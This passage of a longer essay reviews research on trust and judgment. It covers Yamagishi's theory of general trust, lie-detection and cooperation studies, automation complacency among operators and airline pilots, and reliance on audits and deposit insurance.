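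In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi (2011) describes this as a vicious cycle. People who distrust strangers avoid them, so they never find out that they are too pessimistic and never develop social intelligence, his term for the ability to understand one's own and other people's states of mind and use that understanding in social relations. The few strangers they deal with can fool them easily, which deepens their distrust. People with high general trust take more risks, and when someone cheats them, they learn what to look for next time. Yamagishi calls this the emancipation theory of trust because general trust frees people to leave secure relationships when they could do better elsewhere.

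Some invented figures show why poor judgment keeps the shopkeeper where she is. Suppose half of all strangers are honest, and that a deal with an honest one earns her 20 points while a deal with a dishonest one costs her 20. If she is a good judge, who accepts 80% of the honest strangers and 20% of the dishonest ones, her average gain from each stranger who approaches her is:

(½ × 80% × 20) − (½ × 20% × 20) = 8 − 2 = 6 points

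If she is a poor judge, who accepts 60% of the honest and 40% of the dishonest, the same calculation gives 2 points. Suppose each deal with her regular supplier is worth 4 points. A good judge should leave him, but a poor judge should stay. The opportunity cost of the relationship is what someone gives up by staying, and it is important in the theory. If the supplier raised his prices until a deal with him was worth only 1 point, even the poor judge should deal with strangers instead.

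The same figures imply that poor judges have good reason to stay in assured relationships, whatever made them poor judges. A test that found many of them there would therefore not show that assurance had stunted their judgment.

Yamagishi's theory is also mainly about failing to acquire a skill. It gives no particular reason to think that someone who learned to judge strangers in her twenties, and later came to rely on assurance, would lose the skill. Strictly speaking, it predicts that safeguards prevent good judgment from developing, not that they erode it.

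### Americans and Japanese

Yamagishi's theory suggests that Japanese people trust strangers less than Americans do, although many observers have credited Japan with a high level of trust, especially in business, as he notes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*. He and Midori Yamagishi assumed that networks of committed relationships matter more in Japan than in the United States, so that Japanese people rely more on assurance and have less use for general trust. For *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* they surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans, and the answers supported most of their predictions. The American respondents trusted people in general more, attached more importance to reputation, and considered themselves more honest and fair. The Japanese respondents found it more useful to deal with others through personal relations.

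Nobody in the survey had to judge an actual stranger. The Americans may have trusted more because they were better judges, but they may also have been more optimistic, or have met strangers who behaved better.

The same questionnaire gave a less clear result in China. Wang and Yamagishi, in *信任的中、日、美比较研究* (a comparison of trust in China, Japan and the United States), found that 663 Chinese respondents had more faith in human nature than Japanese or Americans but showed less trusting behaviour. Another 56 Chinese people, living in Japan, had higher general trust than those on the mainland. This is the opposite of what one might expect if living in a society full of assurance lowered general trust. But people who emigrate have already left many of their established relationships behind, and 56 is a small sample.

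Experiments give firmer support to the idea that people with low trust look for assurance. In *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996) found that participants were more likely to settle into a committed relationship when social uncertainty was higher, meaning roughly that they had more to fear from partners they could not predict. Participants with low general trust did so more often than those with high general trust, though a third prediction failed. Two further experiments, reported by Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, supported the same two predictions in both countries. Because these experiments treat general trust as the starting point and commitment as the outcome, they show that people choose assurance because they distrust strangers, which is the selection problem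 raised by the shopkeeper's figures, but not that assurance makes anyone more distrustful or less perceptive.

### Judging who will cooperate

In the 1990s, Yamagishi's group turned to how accurately people judge others' trustworthiness. Their main tool was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi (1997), in *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, had participants talk briefly face to face and then predict who had cooperated. Participants with high general trust predicted more accurately than those with low trust. Kikuchi and colleagues concluded that trusting people are prudent rather than gullible, because they start from a favourable expectation but pay attention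 to signs that a particular person doesn't deserve it.

Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust and Belief about Others*, objected that a choice in a prisoner's dilemma is a poor indicator of character, since a player may defect out of greed or only from fear that the other player will. They ran a laboratory experiment with a different game, called the game of enthronement, and could not confirm that trusting people were better judges. People's assumptions about how far others have internalised social norms did predict accuracy. The study started from an older hypothesis by the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski, that cooperative people expect to meet both cooperators and competitors while competitive people expect everyone to compete. If so, competitive people would misjudge cooperators however carefully they looked.

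Shinada, Yamagishi and Krasnow returned to the question in a 2011 working paper, using the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Japanese and American students watched five-second clips of Japanese people and judged how altruistic they were. The more trusting students again judged more accurately.

The most fully reported test of this kind is *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2020). The participants were 107 female first-year psychology students in Japan, in groups of 11 to 16 who had known one another for about three months. Each received 500 yen for a single round of a public goods game. Each group then sat around a table, and each member judged which of the others had contributed at least half of their money.

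On average, the students were right 55% of the time. General trust had a correlation of .22 with accuracy, and of .24 (95% confidence interval .04 to .41) after Hashimoto and colleagues controlled for personality, the share of cooperators in the group and how readily each student called others cooperators. A correlation of .24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. A student whose general trust was one standard deviation above average would have been about three percentage points more accurate, which is an average gain of less than half a classmate judged correctly.

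Those controls matter because, in a group where most people cooperate, a student who readily calls others cooperators will be right more often than a warier one, even if both are guessing. Without the controls, the more trusting students in this experiment correctly identified more of the cooperators (r = .21) but no more of the non-cooperators (r = −.04), which could partly reflect a habit of calling people cooperators.

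After the controls, general trust correlated at .22 with each kind of success, which Hashimoto and colleagues take as a sign that trusting people are better at both. But the two correlations are nearly the same result, because the analysis holds constant how many classmates a student called cooperators and how many really were. With those numbers fixed, each extra cooperator a student correctly identified means one fewer non-cooperator she mistook for a cooperator.

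The spread of the scores also suggests that the students differed little in lasting skill, leaving little for general trust to explain. Each student judged about twelve others. If all the students had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, which is what Hashimoto and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough, because members of a group were judging the same people. Hashimoto and colleagues ask for a more rigorous replication, since both the size of the groups and the share of cooperators varied.

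### Reading relations instead of character

By the late 1990s Yamagishi had refined the theory. People in assured relationships may be poor judges of strangers, but they still need to know how people are connected. The shopkeeper, for example, might benefit from knowing that a new wholesaler is her supplier's brother-in-law and could not cheat her without starting a family quarrel. Knowing this helps her predict what he will do, though it is not evidence of his character.

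A report on one of Yamagishi's research projects in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, proposes two independent forms of social intelligence. One is the ability to detect the nature of the relations between people, and the other is the ability to detect character traits that govern how a person behaves in any surroundings. The report argues that people need the first skill more and the second less when they lose little by staying with the partners they have. When they lose a lot by staying, they benefit from learning to read character. On this view, assurance shifts people's attention toward relations, so they get better at judging those and neglect judging character.

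The main evidence comes from three experiments in *Cheater Detection in Social Exchange* (Yamagishi and Kosugi, 1999). Classmates who had known each other fairly well for a few months tried to work out who had cooperated and who had defected in a prisoner's dilemma. Overall they did no better than chance. Trusting participants were more accurate when the game was anonymous, whereas participants high in social anxiety were more accurate when the players knew who their partners were. The socially anxious participants were also better at judging who in the class liked whom.

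That pattern fits the idea of two skills. Knowing the friendships in a class helps a judge when classmates can identify the player, because she then has friendships to protect, but not when she acts anonymously and has only her own inclinations to follow. But social anxiety is different from a history of assurance, and Yamagishi and Kosugi did not compare people from more and less assured settings. The result for the class as a whole also complicates the interpretation, because if the average was close to chance and some participants did clearly better than chance, others must have done about as well as chance or worse.

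Makimoto, Oki and colleagues (2022), in *人間性の見極めに関する実験的検討* (an experimental study of how people discern character), connect the idea more directly to general trust by hypothesizing that people with low trust judge others by those others' relationships. If they are right, most of the tests in this field are unfair to such people, because a five-second clip of a stranger contains almost nothing about who the stranger's friends are.

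If this idea is right, then when an assured relationship ends, someone who can read relations between people but not their character should still cope well with a new partner who has ties to people she knows, and do badly only with one who has none.

### Judging who is lying

Most people assume that suspicious people are better judges of others. Yamagishi asked students at several Japanese colleges about two proverbs, one advising people to regard everyone as a thief and the other saying that they will never meet a devil as they go through the world. Of these students, 66% thought that believers in the first proverb were smarter. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, found the same assumption among business students. When 46 of them had to choose one of two equally capable managers to interview job applicants after a run of dishonest ones, 39 chose the manager who was suspicious by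 nature.

Carter and Weber then tested whether suspicious people catch more lies. They filmed business students in mock job interviews and chose eight recordings. In four, the applicant told only the truth, and in the other four, at least three substantial lies. All the applicants had been promised an extra $20 if the interviewer believed them. Twenty-nine judges, who had filled in Yamagishi's general trust questionnaire a few days earlier, watched the recordings and decided who had lied.

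Lie detection is a hard test. According to a review that Carter and Weber cite, people on average recognise 47% of lies and 61% of truths. These rates give a d′ of about 0.2, which is only slightly better than guessing.

General trust accounted for 24% of the variance in d′ between judges and was not significantly related to the criterion. Trusting judges caught more of the liars (r = .54) but were not significantly better at recognising the honest applicants (r = .12). Carter and Weber had predicted this difference. They reasoned that people who believe a liar suffer for it and learn from it, while people who wrongly suspect an honest person seldom find out. Trusting judges also reported paying more attention to fidgeting and tone of voice, which earlier research had found to be valid signs of lying. Less trusting judges were wrong about the liars more often but were just as confident.

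This was the clearest support the theory had received, because it measured judges' ability to tell lies from truth separately from their willingness to believe. But the experiment had only 29 judges, who all saw the same four liars. The correlation between general trust and overall accuracy was .53, with a 95% confidence interval from about .20 to .75. With only four liars, one lucky guess raised a judge's detection rate by 25 percentage points, and the result may partly reflect those particular liars.

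Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, tested the hypothesis again and examined whether the prevalence of lies mattered. As they expected, Carter and Weber's finding did not recur. General trust predicted neither how accurately people detected lies nor their truth bias, a general readiness to believe what others say. The prevalence of lies made no difference to either.

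A conceptual replication tests the same idea without copying every detail of the original, so one could argue that the eight interviews brought out a skill that the new materials did not. But accepting this would narrow Yamagishi's theory considerably, because it concerns strangers in general. A skill that people show with one set of recordings but not another would be little help to anyone leaving a secure relationship.

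Another link between personality and lie detection has failed to replicate. *Catching the liar as a matter of justice* reported that people who believe the world is just are worse at detecting lies. David Markowitz, one of Levine's co-authors, did not find this effect in two studies published in 2026, with 176 undergraduates and 352 members of the public.

### Judging who is exploitative

In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* (2018), Manson, Gervais and Bryant report a result that seems to be the opposite of Yamagishi's. They had recordings of 105 students in Los Angeles making small talk with strangers in groups of three. The students had answered a questionnaire on psychopathic traits, including the callousness and manipulativeness that psychologists call primary psychopathy. Another 108 students judged 90-second clips, filling in the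 same questionnaire about the people in them. A third of these judges saw the clips with full sound, a third saw them silent, and a third heard the voices with the words filtered out.

Among the judges who had full sound, the more trusting made larger errors about people who scored high in primary psychopathy. The effect was small and did not appear in the other two groups of judges. Manson and colleagues looked for it only after a reviewer of an earlier draft suggested the prediction.

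Manson and colleagues measured error as the gap between a judge's rating and the person's own answers, so the result does not show that trusting judges were less able to tell dangerous people from harmless ones. A judge who rates everyone as fairly harmless will make the biggest errors about the most dangerous people, even if the judge ranks people as well as anyone does. Manson and colleagues interpret the result similarly, arguing that people with low trust overestimate psychopathy in most of those they meet, while people with high trust underestimate it in the few who have a lot of it. Trusting judges may therefore differ from the others mainly in how much evidence they need before judging someone dangerous, though that could still do them serious harm if they went into business with a highly psychopathic person.

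These results conflict less than they appear to, because each research group measured something slightly different. But together they are not good evidence that trusting people read others better. Yamagishi or people who have published with him carried out every supporting study described above except Carter and Weber's, which did not replicate.

### Applying the results to people who live by assurance

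A solid correlation between general trust and accuracy would show that people who distrust strangers judge them badly. But the theory also holds that life under assurance made them that way. None of these researchers assigned people to live or work under assurance, or compared the accuracy of people who had done so with that of people who had not. According to *Two ways to overcome social uncertainty in social support networks* (2013), few researchers had studied social uncertainty, the theory's key concept, outside the laboratory.

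It doesn't follow that people who live by assurance are poor judges of others, even if they have low general trust and people with low general trust are poor judges. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. Hashimoto and colleagues' correlation of .24 between general trust and accuracy has a square of about .06, so general trust would have to correlate above .97 with freedom from assurance to guarantee a link between assurance and accuracy. No survey of attitudes comes close to that. If assurance affected judgment only through general trust, the implied correlation would be the product of the two. Even a generous guess of .5 for the first link would give .12, which would explain between 1% and 2% of the differences in accuracy.

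The direction of causation is just as uncertain. Carter and Weber list three explanations for a link between trust and skill. Trusting people may take more risks and learn from them. Perceptive people may trust more because they can do so safely, since they will usually notice a cheat in time. Or some other factor may produce both. Relying on assurance would be likely to leave people worse at judging others only if the first explanation is right, because they would take fewer risks and get less practice. Hashimoto and colleagues describe trust and skill as reinforcing each other as they develop. This matches Yamagishi's theory, but it makes the theory hard to test with a questionnaire and an accuracy score taken in the same month.

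The second explanation, that good judges of others can trust more safely, would be most plausible if people had some idea how well they judge. Markowitz (2024), in *Self and other-perceived deception detection abilities are highly correlated*, found that people's ratings of their own ability to detect lies were unrelated to their actual ability. People who can't assess this skill can't sensibly decide to trust because of it, but they could still become more trusting if their dealings with strangers kept turning out well, even without knowing why.

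The first explanation requires that people who express trust in a questionnaire also take risks with strangers, since taking those risks is how they would get their practice. Yamagishi, Akutsu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Component model of general trust*, revised the original questionnaire and showed with 470 players that the new version predicted trusting behaviour in games better than the original did. Hashimoto and colleagues used a scale from that revision, and Carter and Weber used an earlier one.

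### General intelligence as a rival explanation

The most likely candidate for Carter and Weber's "other factor" is general intelligence. In *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* (2014), Carl and Billari analysed decades of answers to the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults that includes a ten-word vocabulary test. Among 13,568 respondents, those with the highest vocabulary scores were 34 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to agree that most people can be trusted, after allowing for education, income, age, race and several other characteristics.

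Sturgis, Read and Allum (2010), in *Does intelligence foster generalized trust?*, used two British studies that had followed people from birth. According to Carl and Billari's summary, intelligence at the age of 10 or 11 predicted general trust at 34, even after allowing for many social and economic differences. Low trust can't easily be the cause of low intelligence here, because a child of ten has not yet had an adult's chances to learn from dealing with strangers.

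Carl and Billari offer two main explanations. Intelligent people may be better at assessing others, and so end up among people who don't betray them. Or they may be better at noticing when anyone would have a strong incentive to cheat, and avoid trusting people then. The first explanation resembles Yamagishi's theory, with general ability in place of practice. The second is about reading incentives, the skill needed to judge an assurance. Under both, people who trust more could fare better with strangers for reasons unrelated to how much assurance they have lived under, and removing the assurance would not reveal any damage.

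Intelligence remains a plausible explanation that none of these studies tested directly. Hashimoto and colleagues controlled for personality but not for intelligence, and Carter and Weber used general trust as the only predictor in their analysis. Neither Carl and Billari nor Sturgis and colleagues measured how accurately people judged others.

Surroundings seem to affect how much people trust. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) bases its conclusion on a study of twins. *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 24,140 British adults by Chris Dawson of the University of Bath. People who scored higher on cognitive tests were more trusting, but the relation was about half as strong among those who had grown up with two or more disadvantages, such as unemployed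 parents. Dawson measured ability in adulthood, after childhood had already affected it, so he could not fully separate the effects of ability and upbringing.

Petrova's account of the finding fits poorly with the idea that protection discourages trust. She writes that a clever child in a place with little crime and reliable institutions easily learns that trusting people is worthwhile, whereas a child in a harsher place sees cooperation rewarded less often. Peysakhovich and Rand found something similar in the laboratory. People who had played under rules that made cooperation profitable were more trusting towards strangers afterwards. Yamagishi's shopkeeper is also safe, but only while she stays with one supplier. Reliable courts and police protect people when they deal with strangers, and so may give them more practice at judging strangers than they would otherwise get.

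## What operators of reliable automation stop checking, 1983 to 2014

Yamagishi's shopkeeper gets little practice at judging strangers because she can depend on her regular supplier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already made a similar argument about industrial plant operators and pilots after computers take over their routine work. An automatic alarm or controller does for them roughly what a contract does for the homeowner.

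Bainbridge wrote that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and sends it oscillating. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the plant needs better control than usual.

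The operator also has to work out what is wrong. That takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. People develop this knowledge by applying it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily the less they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would never acquire those skills. Even an expert needs time to understand the current state of a process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm may have only seconds.

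Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

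*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reassesses Bainbridge's 1983 argument and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable but the problems remain. Her paper was mainly an argument, though, and it combined the claims that operators stop paying attention and that they lose skill, which need separate evidence.

### Failures that people miss when a machine is watching

Human factors researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor or cross-check a machine too little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied it with 40 people and a simple flight simulation. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic system detected and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. For some participants the system's reliability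 stayed constant, at a high or a low level, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were catching substantially fewer of the missed faults than those in the alternating group.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an early report on 24 people, gives more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the system caught 14 of them at its more reliable setting and nine at the other. After 40 minutes, participants whose system alternated between the two settings were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system still caught few. Whether the constant system caught 14 faults or nine made no significant difference, but only about six people were tested at each setting, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate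 one.

These people could all still read a gauge. Both groups in the early report had detected faults well when they practised by hand. In the 1993 experiments, participants whose only task was monitoring did it very well, however reliable the system was. They missed faults when they had two other tasks. In the early version, the researchers had told participants to concentrate on those other tasks, though also to supervise the system.

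For the last 20 minutes of the early version, the researchers switched the automatic system off. People who had used the constant system then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group. This was nearly a removal experiment, but it lacked a group that had worked without the system throughout. A separate experiment in the same report included one. Eighteen people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again, and repeated this sequence four times. Six others never had automation. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance after the return to manual control. Because the groups were small and the periods of automation short, the result is evidence only against a large and immediate effect.

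In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. Eighty students responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Researchers call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed recommendations commission errors, and use "automation bias" for both.

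The students relied heavily on the aid but did not overestimate it. It announced 94% of events, and their average estimate was 81%. They would have seemed like cautious users in a questionnaire about its reliability. The students who felt most strongly that the aid let them hand off responsibility made the most errors of both kinds.

### Warnings, practice failures and a second person

If the problem is attention, seeing a machine fail should restore it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. On the first day, they learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they got an aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the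 aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22% and 18%. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the drop in the warned group was very large.

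The warned students recovered too quickly to have been relearning a skill. They had known how to find faults by hand since the day before, and one missed alarm was enough to make them start looking again. The warning alone had much less effect. In a real spacecraft, however, the first missed alarm might kill the crew before their attention returned.

Experience with one kind of failure did not protect the students against another. Those who had seen missed alarms checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and a third colleague had found that wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more carefully but not to watch for missed alarms. Trainers may therefore have to demonstrate each important kind of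 failure. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Showing failures only in training might avoid some of that loss of trust.

Most of the students who made the wrong repair had not looked at all the readings they needed, but a fifth had and still followed the bad advice. More attention would not have prevented their mistake. They may have lacked the skill to interpret the readings, but they had so little training that they are unlikely to have learned it and then lost it.

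Another remedy is to add a second person. Airliners carry two pilots, and lawmakers who require human oversight of an AI system also hope that a person will catch its mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), using the same flight simulation with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. According to the fuller account in Skitka's NASA report, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. At that rate, two people watching equally carefully and independently should both miss only about 10% of events (31% of 31%).

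Each member of a pair may have watched less because the other was there. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as lone individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. If the two members' lapses were independent, each would have to miss about 56% of events for the pair to miss 31%. There are other possible explanations, since the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through, and both members of a pair may have missed the same events because they were waiting for the same aid to prompt them.

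Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's directives nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive significantly affected either kind of error. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments suggest that some training can still make it less common.

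### When checking less is the right choice

An operator who misses a rare failure may still have been using their time well. Suppose an inspector can spend one minute checking each item a machine produces. A check catches 90% of faults, and a fault that gets through costs 200 minutes of repairs. Checking is worthwhile if:

failure rate × share of faults caught × cost of a fault > cost of a check

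If one item in 20 is faulty, a check saves 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 minutes on average, for one minute of work. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, it saves only 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, so the inspector should use the minute for something else. The break-even point is about one fault in 180 items. Below that rate, an inspector who skips the checks will sometimes let a fault through and look careless, but checking every item would take more time than it saved.

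This policy wastes a lot of time if the machine gets worse and nobody notices. If the failure rate rises to one in 20, each unchecked item leads to an average loss of 10 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a checked one (one minute for the check and one for the faults it misses). An inspector who checks only one item in 50 will go through about 1,100 items, on average, before finding the first fault. Checking so rarely was sensible at the old failure rate, but it makes a change in that rate hard to discover. The calculation also leaves out whatever skill people gain by checking, which a later formal model of AI assistance includes.

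Skitka's first experiment partly supports this defence. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Those with the aid got about 11 more right among the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer among the other 12. The aid therefore helped overall unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In aviation it might do far more harm, because a failure that the automatic systems miss may be the one that leads to a crash.

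The defence fits the results of Parasuraman and colleagues less well. People whose system missed seven faults in ten minutes had much more reason to watch it than people whose system missed two, but they apparently watched no more closely. People who neglected the gauges also did not do measurably better at tracking or managing fuel, so there is no sign that they used the saved attention well.

### Which skills airline pilots had kept

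A few hours with a simulator can show lapses of attention, but a loss of skill probably takes much longer to develop. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A colleague in the other seat carried out their orders but did not point out problems.

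The 16 pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was a little rusty but mostly intact, although Bainbridge had expected such physical skills to deteriorate. Only two of the pilots even sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. When they navigated without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

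Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert the crew to instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows how the pilots responded.

| Faulty instrument | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
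| Airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they had more difficulty deciding which instrument to believe. That is closer to a problem of discrimination, and inattention at that moment doesn't explain most of the trouble. Eleven pilots compared the faulty altimeter with others, but seven of them still strayed from their altitude at some point. With the airspeed failure, no cockpit instrument gave a reliable reading, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem.

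Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had never used automation, so some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual failures. Those who reported practising it at their airline did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971, that gives better evidence that such skills fade. Those researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures, sense of position and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

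Unlike a pilot who has not flown for four months, a pilot supervising a flight computer can follow its work closely and keep practising mentally. Casner and colleagues therefore asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors (r = .56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (r = .76). Perhaps years of not following the automation had weakened their skills, though people whose minds wander easily might also fly worse for other reasons. If the first explanation is right, a warning on the day of the failure comes too late to restore those skills. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis. They suggest that pilots might also monitor the automation more actively, but question whether people can get much better at watching a system that seldom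 fails.

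## Institutions that relied on guarantees, ratings and audits, 1987 to 2019

An airline can retrain a pilot whose skills have faded, but an organisation can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it. It keeps a skill only while it employs people who have it and gives them time to use it. If a pension fund dismisses its credit analysts because a rating agency already grades every bond, the fund can no longer judge bonds itself. Much of the research on this kind of dependence concerns finance, where guarantees and certificates are common and customers leave a record of where they put their money.

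### Guardians who need guardians

Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, asks how people protect themselves when they hand money or decisions to strangers whose work they can't check. They turn to auditors, inspectors, licensing boards, rating firms and insurers, which she calls guardians of trust. But the guardians are strangers too. An investor who can't judge a company's accounts can't judge the auditor's work either, so somebody has to watch the auditor, and somebody else has to watch that overseer. In Shapiro's view, people often respond to a failure of trust by extending more trust.

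Guardians may also have reasons to be lenient. A company pays its own auditor, a single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, and an honest negative report usually ends the relationship. Some swindlers seek inspection because a pass attracts customers, and they hope the inspector will be incompetent or corrupt. Others invent a safeguard by telling investors that an insurer will cover any loss, when the insurer is a shell company that they or their associates run. They give it a reassuring name and a logo much like the federal deposit insurer's. Shapiro finds it curious that even very cautious people fall for this.

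She writes that people who depend on certificates and ratings have "abdicated their distrust to these new guardians", meaning that they check less. Her cases don't show that these people could ever have detected a fraud, and she doesn't compare them with investors who had no guardians. She also leaves open why guardians and other agents so rarely abuse their position when they easily could. Some safeguards also add scrutiny. Insurance can make a firm careless, but an insurer that must pay for mistakes may inspect the firm's books, supervise its hiring and insist on better controls.

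### Audits that check paperwork

Shapiro observed that guardians mostly check whether someone followed accepted procedures, because clients can rarely specify the right result in advance. A surgeon can meet that standard and still perform an unnecessary operation. Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, made a similar point in *The Audit Society* (1997) about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could seldom observe the quality of teaching or care directly, so they examined the systems each organisation said it used to control quality. A school that wanted a good report therefore had an incentive to produce records that auditors could examine, and a company that wants a certificate for an AI system has the same incentive.

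The homeowner's inspector examines the roof itself, while an auditor of the kind Power described would check that the builder had a form for recording roof inspections. The form is weak evidence that the builder is trustworthy, because a bad builder can fill it in as well as a good one. Power thought such audits mainly reassured outsiders, and outsiders who feel reassured have less reason to ask about the work.

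In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that detailed targets and reporting duties meant to restore trust in the professions might damage it, because professionals start working to the targets and protecting themselves against complaints. She also doubted that trust had collapsed, since people who told pollsters they distrusted a profession went on relying on it. She thought people need to place trust well rather than trust more, and that to do this they need information they can question and check. This is close to saying that people need to discriminate between trustworthy and untrustworthy professionals. But Power and O'Neill relied on argument and example, and neither measured whether people who relied on audits had become worse judges.

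### How researchers can tell whether depositors are watching

Deposit insurance allows a better test. A bank lends out much of its deposits, and if too many loans go bad, it may be unable to repay depositors. Depositors without insurance therefore have a reason to prefer strong banks. Insurance removes that reason by promising to repay them if the bank fails. Governments have introduced it at different times, and for some banks or depositors but not others, so researchers can compare people who gained the safeguard with people who didn't.

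Economists call depositors' reaction to a weak bank market discipline. Depositors can demand a higher interest rate from it, or they can take their money elsewhere. Researchers test for the second reaction by asking whether banks with more capital attract more deposits. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A simplified version of the test, for a group of insured and uninsured banks, is:

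deposit growth = a + b × capital ratio + g × insured × capital ratio + other influences

The capital ratio is the bank's capital as a share of its assets, and "insured" is 1 for an insured bank and 0 for any other. The slope b is the extra growth an uninsured bank gets for each extra point of capital, and b + g is the extra growth an insured bank gets. If depositors no longer care how strong an insured bank is, b + g is zero.

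This slope resembles d′ because it measures how differently depositors treat strong and weak banks. A general rise in deposits at insured banks would be more like a change of criterion. Like d′, the slope also falls if depositors merely stop checking which banks are strong.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Huizinga (2004), in *Market discipline and deposit insurance*, compared countries and found that explicit insurance lowers the interest rates depositors require and weakens market discipline. Some discipline remains, since an earlier version of their work, *Market Discipline and Financial Safety Net Design* (1999), found that deposit rates still reflected how risky a bank was. But Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2021) point out in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Bank Risk* that people in countries with generous insurance may differ from people elsewhere. Comparing small, fully insured savers with large,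 partly insured ones in the same country has a similar flaw, since the large savers may already be better informed.

### Russian households after 2004

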